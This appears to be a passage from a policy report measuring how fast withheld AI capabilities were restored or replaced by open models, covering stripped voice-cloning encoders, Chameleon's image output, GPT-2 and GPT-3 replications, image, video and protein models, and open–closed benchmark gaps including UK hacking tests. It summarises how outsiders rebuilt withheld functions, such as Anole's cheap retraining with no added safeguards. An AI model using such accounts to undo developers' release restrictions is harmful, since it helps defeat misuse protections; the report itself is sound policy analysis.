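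The sixth model, Meta's Chameleon, converts text and images into tokens, the small units that a language model reads and predicts, so in principle it can produce text, images or a mixture of the two. Meta published versions that accept both but answer only in text. Because Meta had trained Chameleon on text and images together, Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *ANOLE* that the published weights should still have the ability to make images.

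### The developers' reasons

Suno said it limited Bark's voices to reduce misuse. ByteDance wrote only that it had held back the MegaTTS 3 encoder "for security issues". Kyutai (2025) wanted to prevent abuse, and explained on its project page that this meant making sure people consented to having their voices cloned. Meta (2024) was vaguer about Chameleon, saying that it had tuned the published models for safety, that "risks remain", and that it was not releasing the image generation model at that time.

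ByteDance and Kyutai also gave legitimate users a supervised way to get voices. Researchers could send ByteDance clips of up to 24 seconds, and the company promised to return the corresponding voice files after a safety check. Kyutai supplied hundreds of voices, many from public speech datasets, and invited people to donate their own. It preferred this to watermarking its audio, arguing that anyone running an open model can easily switch a watermark off. It also reported that existing watermarks had not survived its early experiments.

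Mistral's motive looks more commercial. Its launch post, *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), gives no reason for leaving out the encoder. Its download page, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, offers 20 preset voices and directs anyone who wants a custom one to Mistral's platform. Mistral also released this model under a non-commercial licence, although its licence for earlier Voxtral models allows commercial use, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*. In a podcast interview transcribed in xskill's *Mistral*, Pavan Kumar Reddy, who leads Mistral's audio research, described custom voices for businesses as the main use of cloning. Mistral lets customers clone a recorded voice on its platform but withholds what people would need to do it on their own computers, whereas OpenAI largely withholds cloning from the public altogether.

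Kim gives no reason for Supertone's decision.

### What outsiders managed to restore

Chameleon was the quickest case. Meta released the models without image generation on 18 June 2024. On 8 July, 20 days later, Chern and colleagues at the Generative AI Research Lab posted Anole, a version that could produce images. The lag is between five and ten weeks if measured from May, when outsiders first learned from Meta's research paper what Chameleon could do.

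The work also took very little compute. Chern and colleagues retrained fewer than 40 million of Chameleon's 7 billion parameters on 5,859 images, which took about half an hour on eight A100 processors, or roughly four processor-hours. Training F5-TTS from scratch took at least 1,300 processor-hours on the same kind of processor, although F5-TTS is about one-twentieth the size of Chameleon.

The quality of Anole's images is less clear. Chern and colleagues published examples, including a recipe for eggs with a picture at each stage, and judged them high quality. They gave no scores and did not compare Anole with the version Meta had kept, so it is not known whether Anole matched it. Chern, Su and other members of the team later used Anole as the base model in *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025), a study of models that produce pictures as part of their reasoning, but this was not an independent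 assessment of its quality.

Chern and colleagues also warned that they had done nothing to make the restored image function safe. Meta had tuned its published models for safety, but only in their text output. The public therefore got an image generator with fewer safeguards than Meta would probably have built into its own.

MegaTTS 3 took longer. ByteDance released it on 22 March 2025, according to a copy of its release notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. A volunteer known as ACoderPassBy later produced an unofficial encoder. By about July another volunteer, drbaph, had posted *MegaTTS3-WaveVAE*, a package containing the model and an encoder. The lag was therefore at most about four months, or less if the encoder circulated earlier. The operator of a public demonstration, Hugging Face's *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, called the result "by no means the best voice cloning solution"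 but thought it worked pretty well for some purposes. Neither volunteer seems to have published a similarity score.

Bark was public by 24 April 2023, when the developer of a community interface made a first copy of its code, according to a changelog on GitHub (2023). A group called SERP AI released a version that accepted real voices, but the release date is unclear, so the time taken to restore this function cannot be reliably measured. The results were apparently uneven. One user's bug report, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / serp-ai/bark-with-voice-clone issues and pull requests*, is titled "Inconsistent Voice Cloning results", and another user complained that the generated voice differed from the input. Satisfied users rarely file bug reports, so these complaints cannot be used to estimate how often the cloning failed.

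The best-documented attempt to restore cloning in Voxtral only partly succeeded. A programmer got approximate cloning to work, but processing eight seconds of audio took about an hour on an Apple computer, according to a summary on daily.dev. Mistral's complete model starts to speak in a fraction of a second. Mistral's *Voxtral TTS* lists the model as deprecated since 31 October 2026 and recommends a newer one. If nobody did better before then, the restriction held in practice for most of the seven months that Voxtral was current.

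### The one measured restoration

Kim tested how closely voices restored in Supertonic 2 match real speakers, using the published model to imitate 147 people from one recording each and generate 100 new sentences in each voice. A speaker-recognition model then scored the similarity between the results and the real recordings. Different people scored 0.100 on average, and the closest preset voice scored 0.129, hardly more than a stranger. Restored voices scored 0.419 and a second genuine recording of the same person scored 0.680, so the restoration closed about half the gap between the preset and the real speaker. The scores for Voicebox and F5-TTS come from a different speaker-recognition model, so they cannot be compared with these to determine which system clones better.

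All 147 voices moved closer to their targets, and the speech stayed about as intelligible as before, with a word error rate of 5.71% compared with 6.00% for the presets. But for the 44 speakers whose recordings came from a crowdsourced collection, the word error rate rose from 6.65% to 8.86%. Recordings that a fraudster could find online are probably more like these crowdsourced recordings than the other speakers' studio recordings.

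Kim also tested whether an automatic voice check would accept the clones. The answer depended heavily on how strict the check was:

| Share of strangers the check wrongly accepts | Genuine speakers accepted | Restored voices accepted | Preset voices accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100.0% | 89.1% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 98.1% | 47.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 11.6% | 0.0% |

Kim concludes that Supertone had "removed a convenience but not the capability". The figures only partly support this. A restored voice took about ninety seconds to make on a gaming graphics card and would usually pass a lax voice check. But a strict check would reject nearly nine out of ten restored voices while still accepting almost all genuine speakers, so a real part of the capability was still missing. Kim did not test the restored voices on human listeners or on software that detects synthetic speech, and could not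 compare them with the output of Supertone's own encoder, which nobody outside the company has.

Supertonic 2 came out in 2026 and Kim's paper appeared that July, which puts the lag at seven months or less.

### The function nobody seems to have restored

Kyutai released its 1.6-billion-parameter speech model on 3 July 2025 without the encoder, and no one outside Kyutai appears to have publicly restored it. This could mean that the restriction was technically strong, but people may also have had little reason to attack it, because CSM, an open model, could already clone voices in English. In Kyutai's own English test, CSM scored 82.5 for speaker similarity, compared with 77.1 for Kyutai's model.

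French is a better test of demand. Kyutai's model scored 78.7 in French, while the best rival Kyutai tested, a paid ElevenLabs service, scored 63.8. People who wanted to clone French voices therefore had something to gain from restoring the function, but nobody is known to have done so.

Kyutai itself then relaxed its policy by publishing a smaller English model with cloning included. The small model scored 74.9% for similarity, compared with 80.9% for the main model. Kyutai thought it "seems safe to open source" because its score was in line with existing systems such as CSM. In Kyutai's first English test, CSM had scored higher than the main model, so the same argument would have covered the main model too. The later test gave different scores, which shows that such a judgement depends on the choice of test.

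In January 2026, six months after the restricted release, Kyutai published Pocket TTS, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor. Users who run it themselves can clone a voice from any audio sample, according to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*. To download the cloning weights from Kyutai, they must log in and accept conditions that forbid cloning without lawful consent, according to Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*. But the licence allows redistribution, and OpenEnsemble has posted a copy that people can download without logging in or accepting the conditions first. The copy comes with the same rules on consent.

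### Restoration compared with waiting for another model

The six cases side by side:

| Model | Release | Function withheld | Restored by | Lag from release | Evidence of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | By 24 April 2023 | Cloning real voices | SERP AI | Unclear | User complaints |
| Chameleon | 18 June 2024 | Image output | Chern and colleagues | 20 days | Selected examples |
| MegaTTS 3 | 22 March 2025 | Cloning new voices | ACoderPassBy | About 4 months at most | One demonstrator's opinion |
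| Kyutai TTS 1.6B | 3 July 2025 | Cloning new voices | Nobody known | None | None |
| Supertonic 2 | 2026 | Cloning new voices | Kim | 7 months at most | Measured; about half the similarity gap closed |
| Voxtral TTS | 23 March 2026 | Cloning new voices | An independent programmer | Unclear | Approximate and slow |

Restoring voice cloning to the speech models did not make it available any sooner, because other models could already do it. YourTTS and TorToiSe could clone voices before Suno released Bark, and F5-TTS had been available for five months when ByteDance released MegaTTS 3. By March 2026, a single benchmark, *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), included 15 voice-cloning models. Anyone who just wanted to copy a voice would have done better to download one of these than to wait months for a mediocre repair. Restoration was useful mainly to people who wanted a particular feature of the restricted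 model, such as its speed or its control over accents.

Chameleon is the only case that supports the claim that partial release shortens the wait, and it does so only for some purposes. People who only wanted pictures could already use open image generators such as Stable Diffusion. A single model that wrote text and made images in one sequence was harder to get. Chern and colleagues compared Anole with six earlier systems and found only one other open model that could mix text and images in its output, and that model relied on a separate image generator. Almost eleven months after Meta's release, *Thinking with Generated Images* still described this area as less developed, with many open models producing text or images but not both. Restoring Chameleon's image output took 20 days, while independent developers had, by the Anole team's own account, produced few equivalents in almost a year.

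The difference probably depends on which work the published weights saved outsiders. Chameleon was expensive to train, and its weights seem to have kept most of the missing function, so four processor-hours were enough to restore it. Speech models are cheap to train by comparison, and the engineering takes longer than the training. Publishing a speech model without its encoder saves outsiders the training but leaves them with a new engineering problem.

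By this reasoning, withholding one function should delay others the least when the model is large, no open rival exists and the remaining weights still contain the function. But one image model and five speech models are too few to establish a rule. The record is also biased towards success, since people who try to restore a function and fail seldom publish the attempt.

Developers could make restoration harder than it was in these cases. Kim suggests altering the preset voices that come with a model or running part of the model on the developer's own servers, but has not measured how much protection either would give. The second option would also leave users without a complete model to run themselves.

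## Text, image, video and protein models that were withheld, and their open successors

Voice cloners are small and cheap to train, and weaker open ones were already available when Microsoft and Meta withheld theirs. Developers have also withheld models that generate text, images or video, or that predict the shapes of proteins. Open substitutes for these took from about a month to three years to appear, depending on the model and on how good the substitute had to be. Language models had the longest waits and have the most complete records.

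### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. It was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and on familiar topics it wrote reasonable prose about half the time. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It published a paper and a much smaller model but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

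OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. Commey calls the staged release that followed "the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument". OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November, the date of Synced's report, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). The full weights therefore came out 264 days after the announcement.

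Private copies existed well before then. By 20 August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody had yet published a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Some groups were deliberately holding back, including the software company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, which had both adopted staged release. The capability had therefore spread among well-equipped laboratories several months before the public had an open replacement.

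In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, came close to releasing a model the same size as the withheld GPT-2 model. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes how he trained it on processors that Google lent him for free through a research programme. The project took about 200 hours of his time and cost 600 to 800 euros. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to, but then decided against it.

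His copy also turned out to be much worse than the original. OpenAI helped him measure its perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next word: a perplexity of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely words. Leahy published the results in an *Addendum*:

| Test text (lower is better) | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
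| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but had to guess several training settings that OpenAI had not published. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2. It would count as a replication within four months by parameter count, but not by test performance.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, released the first public substitute, OpenGPT-2, on 22 August 2019. This was 189 days after OpenAI's announcement and 75 days before OpenAI released its own full model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they adapted the code for Grover, a similar model built to study fake news, and kept most of its settings. OpenAI had kept its dataset private but described how it chose web pages, so the students followed much the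 same rule. They gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then removed duplicates and very short documents.

The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google donated it through the same programme that had helped Leahy. Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, despite training on different text. They repeatedly tried and failed to get details of OpenAI's evaluation, so their comparison is less exact than Leahy's. It is still reasonable to treat OpenGPT-2 as roughly equal to GPT-2, with a lag of six months.

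OpenGPT-2 did not lead OpenAI to change its schedule. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August and said it had kept to the plan to provide a test case of staged release. It also had evidence by then that the full model would add little to the version already released. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. The delay gave OpenAI time to learn that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, but there is no sign that it prevented much harm.

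Training a model like GPT-2 has since become far cheaper. Willison (2024) reported that anyone could train a model equivalent to the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 by renting a server with eight Nvidia A100 processors.

### Why GPT-3 took longer

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Training it took about a hundred times as much computing as GPT-2, and unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI did not release any smaller versions. It sold access through an online interface, with a waiting list until November 2021. OpenAI said that the interface made misuse easier to stop, and that it would also bring in revenue and spare customers from running such a large model themselves. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane uses the phrase "compute moat" for the protection that high computing costs give a developer.

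Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities examined how other developers built models similar to GPT-3. Cottier studied nine models in detail, consulted about 30 experts and estimated the resources each project had needed. He counted a model as similar to GPT-3 if it generated text in the same way and its training had used at least 10²³ arithmetic operations. Nine models met that definition before Meta's OPT-175B, but none of their developers made the weights widely accessible. As with GPT-2, other companies had the capability long before the public could download a comparable model.

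Cottier considered the cost of computing the main obstacle, and it fell quickly. He estimated that OpenAI spent $12 million on computing for GPT-3's final training run, or $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. Two years later, the equivalent figures for Meta's OPT-175B were about $1.7 million and $6 million. Much of the saving came from newer processors, since an A100 can do up to six times as much of this work as the V100s OpenAI had used. Better public software also helped.

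Expertise could partly make up for a small budget. Cottier estimates that only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022 with $2 million for computing, while about four people with two years' combined experience of training large models could have done it with $10 million, because the larger budget would have covered their mistakes.

Cottier also estimated how much time particular disclosures saved or added. Most of these estimates concern GPT-NeoX-20B, a model made by the volunteer research collective EleutherAI, which was trying to replicate GPT-3.

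| Cause | Project | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open code for training at this scale | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months lost | 1 to 6 months |
| No open code for training at this scale | OPT-175B | 2 weeks lost | 1 to 6 weeks |
| No large open dataset, or code to prepare one | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks lost | 1 to 10 weeks |
| OpenAI published GPT-3's training settings | GPT-NeoX-20B | 1 month saved | 0 to 3 months |

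Missing code and data delayed EleutherAI by about three months in total, and missing code delayed Meta by only two weeks. OPT-175B came out 23 months after GPT-3, so secrecy about code and data explains little of the wait. The delay estimates are rough and rest partly on Cottier's judgement, but even the top of his ranges would leave most of the 23 months unexplained.

Delaying the paper had a more obvious effect. Cottier estimated that OpenAI held it back for four months, partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers to build something similar, but in his view they did not fully appreciate how useful such a model would be until the paper came out.

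EleutherAI never managed to replicate GPT-3. The cloud company CoreWeave gave it free computing to test CoreWeave's new hardware, but training EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B took only about a sixth as many operations as training GPT-3, and the model performed significantly worse. French public agencies supplied roughly €3 million of computing for BLOOM, another open model, while Meta could pay for its own computing.

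The 23-month figure is probably too low. OPT-175B scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, just close enough to satisfy Cottier's rule. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. A reader suggested that OPT-175B might seem worse because people were comparing it with the improved GPT-3 that OpenAI was selling by 2022, but Cottier thought this was probably not an important part of the explanation.

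If OPT-175B does not count, the date moves later by months or even a year. GLM-130B, a Chinese model from August 2022, was probably better than GPT-3, but its developers approved users individually. Meta did the same with LLaMA in February 2023. The first clearly better model that anyone could download without applying was probably Falcon-40B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in May 2023, a lag of about 36 months. A weaker substitute was available much sooner. EleutherAI released GPT-J in June 2021, and it roughly matched a version of GPT-3 one twenty-sixth the size of the full model.

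### Pictures, and questions about pictures

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022 and admitted users gradually, citing misuse and bias. Google announced a rival, Imagen, on 23 May and released neither the code nor a public demonstration, for similar reasons. Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could download, followed on 22 August, 138 days after the DALL-E 2 announcement and 91 days after Imagen's. People who wanted only rough or comic pictures could already use DALL-E Mini, a crude open generator.

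Stable Diffusion's developers planned a staged release, starting with a hosted version. Solaiman reports that somebody leaked the weights 12 days after that version appeared.

Image models spread faster than GPT-3 largely because they cost less to train. Stable Diffusion took about 5 × 10²² operations, roughly a sixth of GPT-3's total, and its developers had A100 chips, which provided more computing per dollar than the chips used for GPT-3. Together these differences suggest a training run about 36 times cheaper. The method saved computing by working on a compressed version of each picture and expanding it only at the end. Academic researchers had already published that method, a non-profit group had assembled billions of captioned web images, and a start-up, Stability AI, was willing to pay for the computers and give the result away.

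Matching Imagen's scores took longer. Researchers often test image generators with the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the statistical features of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. Imagen scored 7.27 on a standard set of captions. In April 2023, 11 months after Imagen, Stability AI's DeepFloyd group released a model that followed Imagen's published design and scored 6.66. The measure doesn't reliably predict which pictures people prefer, so this date for parity is less certain than the first.

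On 14 March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated that GPT-4 could answer questions about pictures. It gave this function to only one partner, Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, while it prepared for wider release. LLaVA, an open model with the same function, appeared 34 days after the demonstration, and MiniGPT-4 followed within the week.

Both teams moved quickly because they trained very little from scratch. They took an existing network that turns pictures into numbers and trained a small layer to convert its output into input for Vicuna, an existing open chatbot. LLaVA's developers then fine-tuned the chatbot as well. OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's ability to process images, but its release of the text-only version helped them build a replacement. They gave that model image captions and object positions, and had it write questions and answers about the images to use as training data.

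Neither model was as good as GPT-4. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions that involve images, GPT-4 scored 56.8%. Alibaba's open Qwen2-VL-72B scored 64.5% in September 2024, so open models took at most 18 months to match GPT-4. OpenAI had made GPT-4's image input available to paying customers a year earlier.

### Video and proteins

OpenAI announced Sora, which generates video from text, on 15 February 2024, with clips up to a minute long. Only safety testers and a small group of artists could use it until 9 December. On 3 December, the Chinese company Tencent released HunyuanVideo, an open model with 13 billion parameters that produced convincing clips of about five seconds. Alibaba's Wan 2.1 followed in February 2025, 12 months after Sora's announcement. Its developers reported a score of 86.2% on VBench, a set of automatic tests of video quality, compared with 84.3% for Sora.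 But Wan's clips were also about five seconds long, and VBench does not test whether a model can keep a scene consistent for a minute. The 12-month lag therefore applies only to short clips.

AlphaFold 3 is an imperfect fit for this series because its developer had a strong commercial reason to withhold it. The model predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. Google DeepMind published it on 8 May 2024 without working code and offered a website that limited daily use and banned commercial work. The company said it had consulted experts on biological risks, but it also wanted to protect the drug-discovery business of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs.

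The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 on 9 September. In a standard test of placing small molecules in proteins, it succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Its weights at first carried a non-commercial licence. In November, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which had similar accuracy. They included the training code and allowed commercial use. Six days earlier, DeepMind had published AlphaFold 3's code and offered the weights to academics who applied. Demand for a substitute was strong from the start, as researchers had protested at the lack of code within days of the original paper.

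### The series

The table gives the first usable substitute for each capability and, where test scores allow, a stricter match.

| Withheld capability | Stated reason | Announced | Open substitute | Standard met | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Deceptive, biased or abusive text | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | Similar perplexity on most datasets | 6 months |
| GPT-3 | Misuse, revenue, ease of use | May 2020 | GPT-J, June 2021 | Usable but much weaker | 12 months |
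| GPT-3 | As above | May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | Within about 2% on 14 benchmarks, later doubted; weights on application | 23 months |
| GPT-3 | As above | May 2020 | Falcon-40B, May 2023 | Clearly better, open to anyone | 36 months |
| DALL-E 2 | Misuse and bias | April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Usable | 4.5 months |
| Imagen | Misuse and bias | May 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Usable | 3 months |
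| Imagen | As above | May 2022 | DeepFloyd IF, April 2023 | Parity on one image score | 11 months |
| GPT-4 image input | Preparation for wider release | March 2023 | LLaVA, April 2023 | Usable but weaker | 1 month |
| GPT-4 image input | As above | March 2023 | Qwen2-VL-72B, September 2024 | Parity on MMMU | 18 months at most |
| Sora | Safety testing | February 2024 | HunyuanVideo, December 2024 | Usable for short clips | 9.5 months |
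| Sora | As above | February 2024 | Wan 2.1, February 2025 | Parity on VBench, short clips | 12 months |
| AlphaFold 3 | Commercial interests and biological risk | May 2024 | Chai-1, September 2024 | Parity on one test | 4 months |
| AlphaFold 3 | As above | May 2024 | Boltz-1, November 2024 | Similar accuracy, commercial use allowed | 6 months |

The length of the lag depended more on access to data than on secrecy about methods. OpenAI did not disclose how GPT-4 handled images, yet a usable open substitute for that function appeared within about a month. GPT-3's method was published, but an open substitute took much longer. The students who built OpenGPT-2 could collect web pages, and protein researchers had the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories had been filling for decades. Good video with accurate descriptions is harder to assemble, which probably contributed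 to the wait for a match to Sora.

The cases differ more clearly in how much computing they needed. LLaVA took about a day to train on eight processors and was released within a month, whereas GPT-3 needed millions of dollars' worth of computing. But Google, CoreWeave, the French state and Stability AI all paid for work by others, for reasons ranging from advertising their hardware to supporting research.

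For the most expensive models, the lag also depended on whether a large company chose to publish. Meta released OPT-175B, Alibaba released Qwen2-VL and Wan, and Tencent released HunyuanVideo. If they had kept these models private, as DeepMind did with Gopher, the lags would have been longer, perhaps by a year or more. A developer predicting how long its lead will last therefore has to guess at its competitors' release policies as well as their technical progress.

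One open release also speeds up the next. Cottier, in a study for Rethink Priorities, calls this a diffusion cascade, in which datasets, tools and smaller models gradually fill in what outsiders lack. LLaVA, for example, was built on Vicuna, which was a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA.

### Another way to count

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes an earlier and much shorter list, with faster times. It gives five examples under the heading "time to proliferate" to support its argument that governments should regulate the most capable models before release. The last column below describes what each figure measures.

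| Original model | Later model | Time to proliferate | What the time measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (pictures of faces) | None | Immediate | Nvidia published the model itself |
| AlphaFold 2 (protein structures) | OpenFold | About 2 years | Announcement to an open reproduction |
| GPT-3 | Gopher | About 7 months | Announcement to the completion of a private model |
| LLaMA | None | About 1 week | Announcement to a leak of the same weights |
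| ChatGPT | Alpaca | About 3 months | Launch to a cheap attempt at imitation |

These five cases differ in kind. DeepMind did not reveal Gopher until December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3. The Alpaca researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model related to GPT-3. They later took their demonstration offline because of cost and safety concerns, but left their code public. Only OpenFold was an independent open model similar in quality to the withheld one. But DeepMind had already published AlphaFold 2's code and weights in July 2021, so scientists waited eight months for the capability rather than two years.

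The five figures average about seven months, but that would be an unreliable forecast. Anderljung and colleagues did not calculate an average, and they warned that the examples were not necessarily typical. Their definition of proliferation includes leaks and private rivals as well as public substitutes, which suits their argument because a regulator has reason to worry about all three. They also estimated that others commonly reproduce or improve on a newly announced result within one to two years, which is closer to the stricter rows of the longer series.

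### What the list leaves out

The longer series is also biased, toward successful copies. People remember Stable Diffusion because it succeeded, while most failed attempts leave no public record. Leahy's weak copy of GPT-2 is known because he wrote about it, and EleutherAI's failure to match GPT-3 is known because the group worked publicly. The series would also omit any capability that nobody tried to copy.

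Google announced Imagen Video in October 2022 but withheld it over concerns about harmful content. It made five-second clips at 1280 by 768 pixels. An open text-to-video model appeared within six months, but its clips were low-resolution and crude. HunyuanVideo, another open model, matched Imagen Video's clip length and approximate resolution in December 2024, 26 months after the announcement. A different open model may have done so a few months earlier, so 26 months is an upper limit.

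The choice of cases and standards changes the average considerably:

| Cases counted | Mean lag | Median lag |
|---|---|---|
| First usable substitute, seven capabilities | 5.7 months | 4.5 months |
| Strictest match with test results, six capabilities | 14.5 months | 11.5 months |
| The same six plus Imagen Video | 16.1 months | 12 months |
| The same seven plus two capabilities with no match yet (hypothetical) | Cannot be calculated | 18 months |

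The six strict matches are OpenGPT-2, Falcon-40B, DeepFloyd IF, Qwen2-VL-72B, Wan 2.1 and Chai-1. DALL-E 2 is not included because there is no comparable score. Voicebox's lag of about 16 months would be well within the range of the others.

The last row shows why unmatched capabilities matter. Analysts tend to leave them out because the length of the wait is still unknown, so the average covers only the capabilities that were easiest to copy. A median can include them as long as they make up less than half the list. GPT-3 was probably still unmatched in November 2022, when Cottier knew of no clearly better model that anyone could freely download. A list made that month would have had to omit GPT-3 or use OPT-175B's 23 months as its wait, and either choice would have made replacement look faster than it was.

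Private copies bias the record in the other direction. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 before any of them published, and companies had built nine models like GPT-3 before one was available to the public. A large company or a government with similar resources therefore had a much shorter wait than the public did.

The cases are also not independent. Stable Diffusion was the open successor to two withheld models, and HunyuanVideo was the open successor to both Sora and Imagen Video. With so few separate releases, one decision by a company such as Tencent or Meta can change the average wait by months.

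## Measured gaps between closed and open models

The known cases of withheld capabilities are too few and unrepresentative to give a reliable average delay. Several groups have instead compared many language models to estimate how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose weights are private. Most of their estimates from 2025 and 2026 fall between three and ten months.

The public could use most of the closed models in these comparisons through paid services. The gaps therefore measure how quickly open developers catch up in general, but a withheld capability may take more or less time to replace.

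### Turning a score into months

To calculate a gap, researchers take an open model's test score and find the date when a closed model first reached it. The gap is the time since that date.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. The units are arbitrary, set by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150.

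Moonshot released the open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, slightly above GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025. The first closed model to score at least 151.6 appears to have been Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind when it was released.

The answer changes if near-equal scores count as a tie, or if the clock starts with the release of the model that Kimi K2.6 overtook:

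| Rule | Clock starts | Gap on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equal scores count as a tie | 5 February 2026 | 2.4 months |
| A closed model first reached Kimi's score | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Time since the release of GPT-5, which Kimi beat | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |

The tie is only an illustration, based on the assumption that Kimi K2.6 matched the best closed models of late 2025, which scored two to three points higher, but not those released on 5 February, which scored about four points higher.

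The 8.4 months since GPT-5's release is the closest of these figures to a substitution lag, because it runs from the release of a particular model to the release of an open model that beats it. The usual gap is shorter because it starts only when closed developers have moved on to something better.

The gap also grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Without one, Kimi K2.6 would have been more than six months behind by 28 May. A gap measured on the day of an open release is therefore usually smaller than an average over several months.

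### Epoch's estimates of the general gap

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average difference in scores was seven points, with an interval of zero to 14.

The gap has varied widely around those averages. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese open model, took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. But in the summer of 2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

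In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months, or eight points, with an interval of seven to 11 points. This does not prove that the gap had widened, because four months is well inside the range for the earlier period and Epoch had also changed its method. It originally averaged the gap across scores, but the newer estimate averages it across days.

Both estimates count statistical ties as catching up. For the 2026 estimate, Epoch drew random samples from its benchmark results, allowing repeats, and recalculated every model's score each time. If the open model beat a closed one in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch counted it as plausibly caught up. This rule favors open models, especially those with few test results, because uncertain scores produce ties more easily.

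### Why eight points took only four months

Eight points seems too large a gap for four months. Epoch estimates elsewhere that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an eight-point rise would take almost seven months. Epoch illustrated the eight-point gap by comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The tie rule explains most of the difference. Epoch allows for ties when it calculates the gap in months, but not when it calculates the gap in points, which is the best closed score minus the best open one. If an open model had to score higher than a closed one to catch up, Epoch's estimate would rise from four months to six.

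The remaining month probably reflects how records advance in jumps. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, 7.8 points more than Kimi K2.6. Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi's score 156 days earlier. At 14 points a year, 156 days accounts for about six of those points. The other two or so are the margin by which Gemini 3 Pro exceeded Kimi's eventual score, and the record gained them in a single day.

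Both four months and six months are defensible estimates of the gap. Six is better if the open model must match the closed one. Four may be more relevant to misuse, since a small difference in score seldom stops anyone from using a model. But a statistical tie means only that the tests cannot distinguish two models, and they may still differ.

### Government tests of hacking ability

A general index can hide a larger or smaller gap in the capability that a developer is worried about. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore measured hacking ability separately. It published the results in July 2026 in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

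AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A technically minded beginner could do some of them, but eight would normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. This four-month gap held at all four levels of difficulty.

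AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack without help. The main test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a model had to break into in a sequence of 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 also matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best at hacking even at its release.

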